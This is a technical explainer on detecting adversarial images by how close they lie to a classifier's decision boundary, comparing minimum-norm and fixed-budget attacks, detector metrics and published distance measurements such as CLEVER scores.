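# Detecting adversarial inputs by the smallness of their perturbations

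## What does an attacker minimise, and what is a detector asked to do?

An adversarial input is an input to a machine-learning classifier that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier assigns it another class. In the standard case, someone changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see, and a network that had output "whale" now outputs "turtle". In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing the effect in image classification. Since then, many researchers have tried to train classifiers that resist such changes. Others leave the classifier unchanged and build detectors, which flag suspicious inputs before anyone acts on the output.

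Some of these detectors rely on the smallness of the change. Many attack algorithms look for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an input, and they tend to stop as soon as the class changes. The altered input is then just inside its new class, where another very small change can move it back out. A detector can test for this without knowing which algorithm produced the input, provided the attacker looked for the smallest change.

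### Regions, boundaries and four ways to measure a change

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one of a fixed set of classes. For an image, x is a list of d pixel values between 0 and 1, so every possible image is a point in a d-dimensional box. A neural network computes one score per class, and f returns the class with the highest score. This divides the box into regions, each with a single class, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the prediction changes. If the scores are linear functions of the input, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) points out, the region around an input is a polyhedron with flat faces, but for a deep network the region is not a polyhedron.

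Write x for a genuine input, meaning one that nobody has altered in order to change the classifier's output, and x + r for an adversarial input made from it. The difference r is the perturbation. To call r small, one has to pick a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single size. The general formula is ‖r‖ₚ = (Σ|rᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and four versions are in common use. Take r = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0), a change to two pixels of a four-pixel image:

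- L0 counts the entries that changed, which gives 2. (It carries the name by convention, since the formula breaks down at p = 0.)
- L1 adds up the absolute changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line length: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- L-infinity is the largest single change, 0.4.

Spreading the same L2 length evenly, as (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), lowers L-infinity to 0.25 but doubles L0 to 4 and raises L1 to 1. An attack that is small in one norm can therefore be large in another. Carlini and Wagner treat these norms as reasonable approximations of how different two images look to a person, but note that no distance metric captures this perfectly.

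### Two optimisation problems

A minimum-norm attack tries to solve this problem:

minimise ‖r‖ₚ subject to f(x + r) ≠ f(x) and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

The last condition keeps the result a valid image. The size of the smallest r that meets these conditions is the adversarial radius of x, the distance from x to the nearest point that the classifier puts in another class. Every input has an adversarial radius, including one that somebody has already attacked. Some papers use the true label y in place of f(x), which changes the problem only when the classifier already mislabels x. The answer is then r = 0. In a targeted attack, the classifier must output one particular wrong class, not just any wrong class.

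Nobody has a closed-form solution for the smallest perturbation that fools a deep network, so algorithms approach it step by step. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) stress in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the distance these algorithms return is only an upper bound on the true minimum.

A fixed-budget attack swaps the objective and the constraint:

maximise L(x + r, y) subject to ‖r‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

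Here ε is a radius the attacker sets in advance, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives the correct class y less probability. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) based their account of robustness on this maximisation, and trained networks to keep the loss low even at this maximum.

The second problem gives an attacker no reason to stop at the boundary. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. With two classes, each has probability 0.5 on the boundary, so the loss is about 0.69. If the attacker lowers the probability of the correct class to 0.01, the loss rises to about 4.6. The whole increase counts towards the objective, and crossing the boundary adds nothing extra. In one experiment, Mądry and colleagues started from 100,000 random points around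 each of several images and continued until the loss levelled off, rather than stopping when the class changed.

In *AttackBench*, a benchmark of attack algorithms, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) describe the two problems as opposite choices in one trade-off, where higher confidence in the wrong class requires a larger perturbation.

### Which attacks solve which problem

Six attacks come up again and again in the detection literature.

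- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a fixed-budget attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute the gradient of the loss once and move every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the resulting inputs, at an average confidence of 97.6%, so these inputs were mostly nowhere near a tie between classes.
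- Projected gradient descent (PGD) is also fixed-budget. It repeats the sign step with a smaller step size, and after each step it moves the point back into the allowed set if it has strayed outside.
- DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack. It treats the classifier as linear around the current point, jumps to the nearest boundary of that linear version, and repeats until the class changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then multiply the perturbation by 1.02 so that it lands on the far side.
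- The Carlini-Wagner attack is minimum-norm in its usual setting. It minimises the size of r plus a constant c times a penalty, and looks for the smallest c that still produces the wrong class. The penalty is the lead of the strongest other class over the target class, with a floor at −κ. At κ = 0 the attack gains nothing by winning with more than a tie. At higher κ it pays for confidence with a larger perturbation.
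- The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) is minimum-norm. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally Distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, designed it for L1, L2 and L-infinity. It follows the decision boundary towards the point closest to the genuine input.
- The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) comes from Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. It takes PGD-like steps within a budget ε, but shrinks ε whenever the current point is misclassified and enlarges it otherwise, so the point oscillates around the boundary in ever smaller swings.

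The families can differ greatly in the size of their perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured perturbations as a fraction of the L2 length of the image. On GoogLeNet, a network for large photographs, DeepFool averaged 0.0019 and FGSM 0.047, roughly 25 times as much. On a small network for handwritten digits, the ratio was 5. Some of the difference comes from the set-up. They gave FGSM a single ε per classifier, the smallest that fooled it on 90% of the images, so images that needed less still received the full ε. An attacker who fixes one budget for all images will also perturb some of them more than necessary.

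The names "fixed-budget" and "minimum-norm" describe an attack's goal more than its code. Cinà and colleagues turned fixed-budget attacks into minimum-norm ones by searching over the budget ε. The search doubles ε after a failure, halves it after a success, then narrows the range by bisection, for ten runs in all. They scored each attack by how closely its perturbations matched the smallest found by any of their attacks, with 100% for a perfect match. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a PGD variant with an adaptive step size (APGD) scored 97.5% in L-infinity with the search added. DeepFool, which minimises by design, scored 46.8%. It stops at the first boundary crossing it finds, so the resulting input can be very close to a boundary but much farther from the original than necessary. A detector that looks for closeness to the boundary may well catch such an input, despite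 the attack's poor score. A claim that a detector catches PGD is hard to interpret without knowing ε and whether the attacker searched over it.

### Why an attacker would keep the change small, and when not

An attacker's obvious motive for keeping a perturbation small is to avoid notice. A visible change would reveal the attack to anyone who might look at the image, and an automatic check on the input could also detect it. This reasoning underlies what *EagleEye* (Ji, Zhang and Wang, 2018) calls the minimality principle, the premise that an attacker seeks the smallest perturbation that produces the wanted misclassification. Such perturbations can be extremely small. Carlini and Wagner could make a large ImageNet classifier err by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

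Researchers have a second motive, which probably explains more of the published algorithms than the first. Once attacks with full access to a network almost always succeed, their success rates no longer show which attacks are better. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) observe in *Walking on the Edge* that evaluations then typically compare only the size of the perturbation. Minimum-norm attacks are also convenient for measuring a classifier, because a single run gives its accuracy at every perturbation budget. Neither reason has anything to do with hiding, so the large number of minimising algorithms is weak evidence about what a criminal would do. Research practice also varies. Scionis and colleagues complain that current benchmarks still test each model at a single, arbitrary ε.

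An attacker who only wants to avoid notice needs a perturbation below the threshold of notice, and any size below it will serve. There are good reasons to spend the slack:

- Image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding to those values rarely affected FGSM at ε = 0.1, but that they could not ignore it for their own much smaller perturbations, which sometimes needed a repair step afterwards.
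- An adversarial input made on one network often fools another. The same authors used high-confidence inputs, with κ above zero, to carry attacks from an undefended network over to a defended one.

In other settings, the attacker has no reason to keep the perturbation small. Modified malware must still work as malware, but if no person inspects the file, the size of the change can only affect how software handles it. Hidden voice commands are sounds that a speech recogniser treats as speech but a human listener does not. They need not resemble any genuine recording, so Carlini and Wagner do not count them as adversarial examples in the strict sense.

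*MiniFool* (Flek, Janik and colleagues, 2025) attacks classifiers of particle-detector data to see how far their output depends on measurement error, with no adversary involved. It divides each change by the experimental uncertainty of that measurement, then minimises the total size of these scaled changes plus the distance to a target score, typically zero for the original class. The perturbations stay plausible, but the search aims for the target score rather than the decision boundary, so it can go well past the boundary. In a test on handwritten digits, the classifier labelled one perturbed 9 as a 4 with 93% confidence.

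### The detector's task and how to score it

A detector receives an input and must decide whether it is genuine or adversarial. It never receives the original x, so it cannot measure r by subtracting x from the input. It can use only the received input and the classifier's behaviour around it. In practice, it scores how suspicious the input is and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 genuine and 100 adversarial inputs, and the detector flags 50 of the genuine inputs and 90 of the adversarial ones. The false positive rate is the share of genuine inputs that it flags, here 5%. Recall is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags, here 90%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial, here 90 out of 140, or 64%.

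Unlike the other two figures, precision depends on how common attacks are, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of genuine and adversarial inputs. Suppose the same detector runs on a service where one input in a thousand is adversarial. Out of 100,000 inputs, it catches 90 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flags 4,995 genuine inputs, so its precision is below 2%. With equal numbers of genuine and adversarial inputs, its precision would be 95%.

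The classifier's errors make false positives harder to avoid. Flek and colleagues took about 200 digit images that their network classified correctly and about 200 that it misclassified, and attacked both groups with increasing strength. Confidence in the original prediction dropped much faster for the misclassified images. These images were genuine but easy to flip, so a detector that treats ease of flipping as a sign of attack could flag them.

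AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random genuine one. If three genuine inputs score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and two adversarial inputs score 0.4 and 0.7, the adversarial input has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

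A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless. If 5% of genuine inputs score above every adversarial input and the other 95% score below all of them, AUROC is 0.95. But an operator who can tolerate only a 1% false positive rate has to put the threshold above every adversarial score, so recall is zero. Recall at a stated low false positive rate is therefore more informative for deployment.

### What the attacker knows

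An oblivious attacker does not take the detector into account. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and adds a condition to the optimisation problem, so x + r must both change the class and keep the detector's score below the threshold.

Whether an attacker accounts for the detector is separate from how much they know about the classifier. Carlini and Wagner assume complete access to the network, including its architecture and all its parameters, which is called a white-box attack. A white-box attack on the classifier is still oblivious if the attacker leaves the detector out of the objective. So a reader can't tell from a detection paper's list of strong white-box attacks whether anyone tried to evade the detector. There is reason to check, since Pintor and colleagues write that the vast majority of defences published in the years before their paper later turned out to be ineffective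 against more powerful white-box attacks. Recall against an oblivious attacker is best read as an upper bound on recall against an informed one.

### Three meanings of "attack-agnostic"

Papers on detection often call a method attack-agnostic, and the phrase can make three quite different claims.

It can mean that nobody trained the detector on attacks. A detector that computes a fixed quantity, such as an estimate of the adversarial radius, meets this condition, but one that learns to separate genuine inputs from PGD inputs does not.

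It can also mean, more strictly, that nobody tuned the detector on attacks. Even a fixed quantity has settings, such as a norm, a number of steps and a threshold, and a designer who picks the combination with the best AUROC on a batch of FGSM inputs has tuned the detector on FGSM. The threshold can be set without attacks, at the 95th percentile of the scores of genuine inputs, which fixes the false positive rate at about 5% on similar data. The other settings are harder to choose without attacks.

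Here, an attack-agnostic detector is one built and tuned without examples of the attack it will face. A detector tuned on FGSM and tested on Carlini-Wagner meets this definition, but only with respect to Carlini-Wagner.

The last meaning is that the detector works equally well on all attacks. This is a claim about results, and no way of building a detector guarantees it. Detectors that rely on perturbations being small may do worse on fixed-budget attacks with a large ε, which can move an input far past the decision boundary. Building the detector without attack examples does not make it better at detecting such inputs.

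## Why does a minimal perturbation leave the input next to a decision boundary?

The question has an exact answer for a linear classifier with two classes. Such a classifier computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant, and picks the class from the sign of the score. The decision boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0. It is flat and perpendicular to w.

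### The smallest perturbation in a linear classifier

A perturbation r changes the score by w·r, since f(x + r) = f(x) + w·r. To reach the boundary, an attacker needs w·r = −f(x). For a given length of r, the score changes most when r points along w or directly against it. Any part of r that runs parallel to the boundary adds length without changing the score. The smallest L2 perturbation is therefore

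r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

and its length, the adversarial radius of x, is |f(x)| / ‖w‖. DeepFool applies this formula at every step, with the gradient of the score in place of w.

If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the genuine input is x = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. Since ‖w‖ is 5, the radius is 20/5 = 4. The minimal perturbation is −(20/25)(3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which moves the input to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0. An attacker who changed only the second coordinate would have to move it by 5, and one who changed only the first, by 6.67.

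The two classes tie at a score of zero, so the attacker has to go slightly further. With DeepFool's 2% overshoot, the attacked point is (0.552, 0.736) and its score is −0.4. It is therefore 0.4/5 = 0.08 past the boundary, while the genuine input is 4 away from it.

The attacked input is one-fiftieth as far from the boundary as the original, and in a linear classifier this ratio is the same for every starting point. But a detector doesn't have the original to compare with. A genuine input might be 0.1 from the boundary, while an attacked one that started at a distance of 10 ends up 0.2 past it. A threshold that flags inputs close to the boundary can't classify both correctly. Such a threshold can separate all genuine inputs from all attacked ones only if the farthest genuine input is less than fifty times as far from the boundary as the nearest.

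### What random noise does to the two points

Suppose a defender adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the input. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the class, and that component is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A point at distance D from the boundary therefore changes class with probability Φ(−D/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

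With σ = 1, the genuine point changes class with probability Φ(−4), about 0.00003, and the attacked point with probability Φ(−0.08), about 0.47. If the defender classifies ten noisy copies of each point, the chance that at least one changes class is about 0.03% for the genuine point and 99.8% for the attacked one.

This works only if the noise level suits the points' distances from the boundary. At σ = 0.02, the attacked point is four standard deviations from the boundary and changes class as rarely as the genuine point did before. At σ = 40, both points change class almost half the time.

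The formula holds in any number of dimensions, but the length of the noise grows with the square root of that number. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so noise with standard deviation σ has a length of about 55σ. The noise changes the class of one copy in a hundred when σ is about D/2.33, and it is then about 24 times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation. An image can therefore keep its class under a lot of random noise and still have a small adversarial radius.

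### Why the result does not need a flat boundary

*Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) defines a network's decision boundary as the set of points that have points of two different classes within every distance of them, however small. Suppose that r is the smallest perturbation that changes the class of an input x, but that x + r is inside its new region with some room on all sides. The attacker could then shrink r slightly and still get the new class, so r would not be the smallest. The smallest perturbation therefore ends on the boundary, whatever the boundary's shape.

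The argument requires that scaling down the perturbation r reduces its norm. This is true for L1, L2 and L-infinity but not for L0, which counts the changed pixels and so stays the same when each change is halved. An attack that minimises L0 therefore doesn't need to keep each change small, and Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020) note in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* that such attacks change the chosen pixels as much as possible. The perturbed input can then be well inside the new region.

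Practical attacks only approximate the minimal perturbation. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) tested DeepFool on CIFAR-10 by multiplying each perturbation by a factor γ between 0 and 1 and classifying the image again. If a perturbation is minimal, any γ below 1 should restore the original class. But the share of misclassified images dropped sharply only near γ = 0.9, so DeepFool's perturbations were typically about 10% too large. They also weren't perpendicular to the boundary, as the smallest L2 perturbation is. Adding a step that corrects the direction reduced the median perturbation from 0.15 to 0.10.

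By these figures, a typical DeepFool perturbation is 50% longer than it needs to be. But a 10% overshoot on a perturbation of length 0.15 still puts the attacked image only about 0.015 past the boundary.

Some evidence also suggests that the linear formula is a fair guide to deep networks. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from genuine images to their adversarial versions and found that the network's score for the target class changed almost linearly.

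### The last step of an iterative attack

Ji and colleagues have an argument that does not depend on finding the minimum. Suppose an attack changes the input in steps and stops at its first success, after step t. Then x + r(t−1) still has the original class and x + r(t) has the new one, so the boundary passes between them. The attacked input can be no farther from the boundary than the length of the last step:

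distance to the boundary ≤ ‖r(t) − r(t−1)‖

Two of the attacks that Ji and colleagues consider change two entries of the input per step. They conclude that the adversarial input is extremely close to the boundary, because the last two iterates differ in only two entries. They derive this from the minimality principle, but it follows from the stopping rule alone.

How much this shows depends on the step size, and on the norm:

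- The two-entry attacks set each chosen entry to its highest or lowest value. On a scale from 0 to 1, two such changes can have an L2 length of 1.41. If the CIFAR-10 figures above use the same scale, that is more than nine times the median DeepFool perturbation. The last step is small in L0 but can be very large in L2.
- FGSM takes a single step, so the bound equals the whole perturbation and says nothing about closeness.
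- DeepFool usually succeeds in fewer than four steps, according to Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, so its last step can be a large share of the total. It ends much closer than the bound suggests because each step aims at the boundary.
- A sign step that moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 has an L2 length of 0.22. An attack that stops after such a step is within 1/255 of the boundary in L-infinity. In L2, though, it could have overshot by more than the genuine image's original distance.

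An attacker who wants a smaller perturbation can narrow the gap between the last two iterates with little computation. Classifying their midpoint shows which half contains a boundary crossing, and ten such halvings shrink the gap by a factor of 1,024.

The Carlini-Wagner attack ends near the boundary because it keeps reducing the perturbation after it first succeeds. When its confidence setting κ is zero, the penalty for failing to change the class vanishes as soon as the class changes. The remaining distance term then pulls the point back towards the genuine input until it meets the boundary again. Rottmann and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions, that a successful L2 version of the attack converges to a point on the boundary.

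### What a defender can observe

When an input is close to the decision boundary, we can observe that its adversarial radius is small, noise often changes its class, small changes to it produce a large response, and it tends to return to its original class.

A small radius is the most direct sign, but it is useful only if genuine inputs have larger ones. Ji and colleagues support this assumption with a theorem from statistical learning theory, which states that an input's radius is at least φ(x) divided by the product of the sizes of the network's weight matrices, where φ(x) is √2 times the gap between the two highest class probabilities. A confident prediction therefore guarantees some distance from the boundary, but the guarantee is weak for deep networks because the product grows with every layer. If ten layers each have a weight matrix of size 10, the product is ten billion, and even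 complete confidence guarantees a radius of only about 0.00000000014. The theorem makes it plausible that confident genuine inputs have larger radii, but how much larger has to be measured. It also guarantees almost no radius for genuine inputs that the classifier is unsure about.

The response to small changes is usually measured through the loss. Li, Wang and Wu (2020), in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, use the length of the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, computed for the class that the network predicts. In the worked example, let f(x) be the lead of one class's score over the other's, and convert the scores into probabilities in the usual way, with a softmax function. If p is the probability of the predicted class, the gradient has length (1 − p)‖w‖, or

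‖w‖ / (1 + e^|f(x)|)

For the genuine input this is 5/(1 + e²⁰), about 0.00000001. For the attacked one it is 5/(1 + e^0.4), about 2.

The slope of the score is 5 at both points, so the whole difference comes from the softmax, which flattens out once one class has a large lead. A defender who measured how the raw scores respond would see nothing unusual in this example. Real networks show the same flattening. When Burfitt and colleagues trained networks well beyond the point of best test loss, inputs far from the boundary increasingly had gradients close to zero, and the computer rounded many of these gradients to exactly zero.

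Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion for networks with several classes, but they measure distance to the boundary in the network's last hidden layer. Two points can be close in that layer but far apart in pixels, so a large gradient is only indirect evidence of a small adversarial radius.

### Does the attacked input return to its original class?

When a classifier has only two classes, an attacked input that changes class again must return to its original class. A defender who finds a small change that flips the attacked input has therefore also recovered the original classification.

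With more classes, the nearest boundary may lead elsewhere. For a linear classifier with one score per class, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the L2 distance from an input to its boundary with class k as

(lead of the predicted class over class k) / ‖difference between the two classes' weights‖

The nearest class is the one with the smallest ratio of score gap to weight difference, which may not be the class with the second-highest score. A class that trails by 3 points with a weight difference of 5 is at a distance of 0.6, while one that trails by 2 points with a weight difference of 1 is at a distance of 2. Just after an attack, the new class's lead over the original class is close to zero, so the original class is usually the nearest, though a third class can be closer.

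More precise attacks are easier to undo because they stop closer to the boundary they crossed. Suppose an attack moves an input from class A into class B, which at that point is a strip only 0.1 wide with class C on the other side. If the attack goes 0.01 past the boundary, the smallest further change that alters the class leads back to A. If it goes 0.08 past, the input is only 0.02 from C, and the smallest such change leads there instead.

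In a targeted attack, the nearest other class may not be the input's original class. An attacker who starts in A and targets C may have to pass through B, and then stops just across the boundary between B and C, so the nearest other class is B. The last-step argument then shows only that the previous iterate had some class other than the target, not necessarily the original one.

In experiments, the original class often comes back anyway. Rottmann and colleagues ran the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack on images and then ran it again on the results. The second attack returned 4,997 of 5,000 images to their original class on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 486 of 500 on ImageNet. Ji and colleagues used random changes and a majority vote over the resulting classes. On CIFAR-10, they recovered the original class for 66% of the inputs that they had detected from one of the two-entry attacks. They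 had chosen the target classes at random, which may partly explain the lower rate, but the attacks and recovery methods also differed.

### Attacks that go past the boundary

The derivation depends on the attacker stopping at the boundary, and a fixed-budget attack doesn't have to stop there. In the worked example, an attacker with an L2 budget of 6 who wants the highest loss uses all of it. The first 4 units bring the point to the boundary and the other 2 carry it past. With a budget of 8, the point ends up as far inside the new class as it was inside the old one. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, ran an iterative version of FGSM on real images for ten steps, regardless of when the class changed.

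A minimum-norm attack can also go past the boundary if the attacker requires a confidence margin, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does when κ is above zero. The attack then stops where the target class leads by κ, which is κ/5 past the boundary in the linear example. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that at κ = 0, any slight further perturbation may undo the misclassification.

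The table shows what a defender would see in each case, with noise of standard deviation 1.

| Input | Length of perturbation | Distance from boundary | Chance of class change under noise | Length of loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0 | 4 | 0.00003 | 0.00000001 |
| Minimum-norm, 2% overshoot | 4.08 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 2.0 |
| Minimum-norm, κ = 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Fixed budget of 6 | 6 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
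| Fixed budget of 8 | 8 | 4 | 0.00003 | 0.00000001 |

As κ increases, the gradient shrinks much faster than the sensitivity to noise. At κ = 5, noise still changes the class about one time in six, but the gradient is sixty times smaller than for the attack without a margin. The attack with a budget of 8 is identical to the genuine input on every measure in the table except the length of the perturbation, which the defender cannot see.

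Work on real networks also suggests that minimal perturbations leave inputs near a decision boundary. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes default Carlini-Wagner inputs as close to the boundary and high-confidence ones as generally farther away. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a higher confidence setting produced smaller gradients at the adversarial inputs, and the predicted confidence usually rose too.

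κ is a lead in score, so a given κ does not correspond to a fixed distance. If the lead grows by 100 points per unit of distance, a κ of 5 moves the input only 0.05 past the boundary, but if it grows by 1 point, the same κ moves the input 5 past it. This could explain why Ji and colleagues found some adversarial inputs that had small radii even though the classifier labelled them with high confidence. An attacker who sets a high κ may therefore produce an input that is closer to the boundary than expected.

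Li and colleagues found that the length of the loss gradient clearly separated genuine images from L2 adversarial ones, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but did not clearly separate them from L-infinity ones. They attribute the difference to the norm, because an L-infinity attack does not directly limit the L2 length of the perturbation. But their L2 attacks (DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and a third method) minimised the size of the perturbation, while their L-infinity attacks (FGSM and PGD) used a fixed budget, so the attacks differed in objective as well as norm. The objective is the more likely cause, because a minimal L-infinity perturbation also ends on the boundary. Testing an L-infinity attack that minimises its perturbation would help to settle the question.

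## Are adversarial inputs in fact closer to the boundary than genuine ones?

Minimum-norm attacks leave inputs much closer to the decision boundary than genuine ones, several hundred times closer in one experiment. Fixed-budget attacks can leave them closer or farther, depending on the budget. Published measurements seem to contradict each other, mostly because researchers studied different attacks and sometimes measured the distance to different classes.

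### What a CLEVER score estimates

Attacks give only an upper bound on the adversarial radius. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), which estimates a lower bound without running an attack.

Let g(x) be the lead of the predicted class's score over the score of some other class. The prediction can switch to that class only once g has fallen to zero. If g never changes by more than L per unit of distance near x, a perturbation of length r lowers it by at most L × r, so the switch needs a perturbation of at least

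g(x) / L

In the earlier linear example, the lead was 20 and the slope was 5 everywhere, so the bound is 4, which is the exact radius. In a deep network the slope varies, and a single steep spot near x raises L and lowers the bound.

There is usually no formula for L, so CLEVER estimates it from the slope at many random points in a ball around x. It keeps the largest slope from each batch of points and fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the finite upper end of this distribution serves as the estimate of L. The distance to any other class is estimated by the smallest score over all other classes. The software manual *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) adds that the score can never exceed the radius of the ball, because the slope may be steeper outside it.

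Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that CLEVER only estimates a bound, and the estimate can be wrong. His counterexample puts a rounding step in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network. The output is then flat almost everywhere and jumps only where the rounding changes, so the slope is zero at randomly sampled points and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. Numerical rounding inside a network can have a similar effect. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses the raw scores, which the softmax has not flattened, and samples enough points to get past a small flat patch. It accepts that a rounding layer remains a problem. I expect the reply to hold most of the time for ordinary networks, but a high CLEVER score is still weaker evidence than a low one.

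### CLEVER scores for 100 images

In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) computed CLEVER scores for the first 100 test images of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and for adversarial versions of the same images made with four attacks. The attacks were FGSM, Carlini-Wagner, the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps, and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which tries to change as few pixels as possible.

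| Inputs | MNIST, any other class | CIFAR-10, any other class | CIFAR-10, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.56 | 0.385 | 0.483 |
| FGSM | 0.109 | 0.274 | 0.357 |
| BIM | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.109 |
| JSMA | 0.055 | 0.013 | 0.092 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0004 | 0.0005 | 0.104 |

On CIFAR-10, the genuine images score 770 times as high as the Carlini-Wagner inputs when a change to any other class counts. On MNIST the ratio is almost 8,900. This result doesn't depend much on how well CLEVER estimates slopes. Without a confidence margin, the attack ends where the lead g is almost zero, and dividing it by any reasonable slope gives a tiny score. Goodfellow's objection applies more to the genuine images' score of 0.385, but even if that were ten times too high, the CIFAR-10 ratio would still be 77.

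The FGSM result on CIFAR-10 is much weaker. The 90% confidence intervals are 0.385 ± 0.185 for genuine images and 0.274 ± 0.163 for FGSM inputs. They overlap heavily, and 100 images are too few to establish a difference. On MNIST, FGSM inputs scored about a thirtieth as high as genuine images.

JSMA minimises the number of changed pixels, so it need not stop near the boundary. Its inputs still scored 30 times lower than genuine ones on CIFAR-10.

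The sample is small partly because CLEVER is slow. Zhao and colleagues needed about 1,150 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card to score the distance to any other class. That is too slow for a practical detector, and theirs instead uses how much effort it takes to attack an input.

### Fixed-budget attacks can leave inputs farther away

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, found that adversarial images were, on average, farther from the boundary than genuine ones. Their default set-up was a seven-layer convolutional network with 93.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, attacked by PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. To measure distance, they ran DeepFool towards the nearest boundary and then used a binary search to locate it precisely. The mean L2 distance was 0.27 for genuine images and 0.37 for adversarial ones.

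They also followed the straight line from each genuine image to its adversarial version. On average, the scores of the two classes crossed 43% of the way along, so the remaining 57% of the perturbation moved the image further into the wrong class. The second part is 1.33 times as long as the first, close to the ratio of 1.37 between the measured distances. This fits the linear example, in which an attack that uses its whole budget ends farther from the boundary than it started if the budget is more than twice the original distance. In this experiment, the perturbation was about 2.3 times the distance to the crossing.

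Roth and colleagues conclude that a simple difference in distance cannot explain why adversarial inputs are detectable. This conclusion is fair for PGD at this budget, but it doesn't extend to minimum-norm attacks. The budget was the smallest that fooled the network on almost all images, so PGD perturbed images close to the boundary far more than was necessary to fool the network.

An attack can overshoot the boundary by moving an image much farther than necessary. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, trained a 12-layer network to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10 and searched for the closest boundary point to each image. For one ship, the boundary was 0.178 away. An attack that minimised the loss for the label "plane" within an L2 budget of 0.5 moved the image 0.494, nearly three times as far. For another image, the boundary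 was 2.14 away, so no attack with that budget could succeed.

Training a network to resist attacks may not remove this overshoot. *Not So Robust After All* (2023) used DeepFool to measure distances from CIFAR-10 images to the boundary of a small ResNet (a common type of convolutional network). Even after the network was trained against L-infinity attacks, the mean L-infinity distance was smaller than the training budget.

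### Genuine images are also a few steps from a random class

In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) counted how many steps an attack needs to get an image classified as another, randomly chosen class. They sampled 1,000 ImageNet images and used ResNet-101, a large pre-trained network. Genuine images and adversarial images from an attacker who ignored the detector both needed very few steps, so the step count could not distinguish them.

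The attack they used helps explain this. It was designed to swap the probabilities of the true class and the target, not just make them equal, so that the network would be as confident in the wrong class as it had been in the right one. An attacked image then ends up roughly as far inside its new region as it was inside its old one.

When the attacker also optimised for robustness to random noise, the adversarial images needed more steps than genuine ones to cross the boundary. After 400 iterations, the middle 40% of step counts for the two groups hardly overlapped. Yu and colleagues' detector therefore rejects inputs that are too hard to move across the boundary, while Zhao and colleagues' detector rejects inputs that are too easy to move.

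Step counts are a poor substitute for distance, though, as the attacks' running times show. On ImageNet, reaching a chosen class took an average of 0.40 seconds from a genuine image and 1.06 seconds from a PGD image. Reaching any other class took 4.5 seconds from a genuine image and 0.14 seconds from a PGD image. The two times for genuine images can't both reflect distance, because the nearest other class is never farther away than a chosen one.

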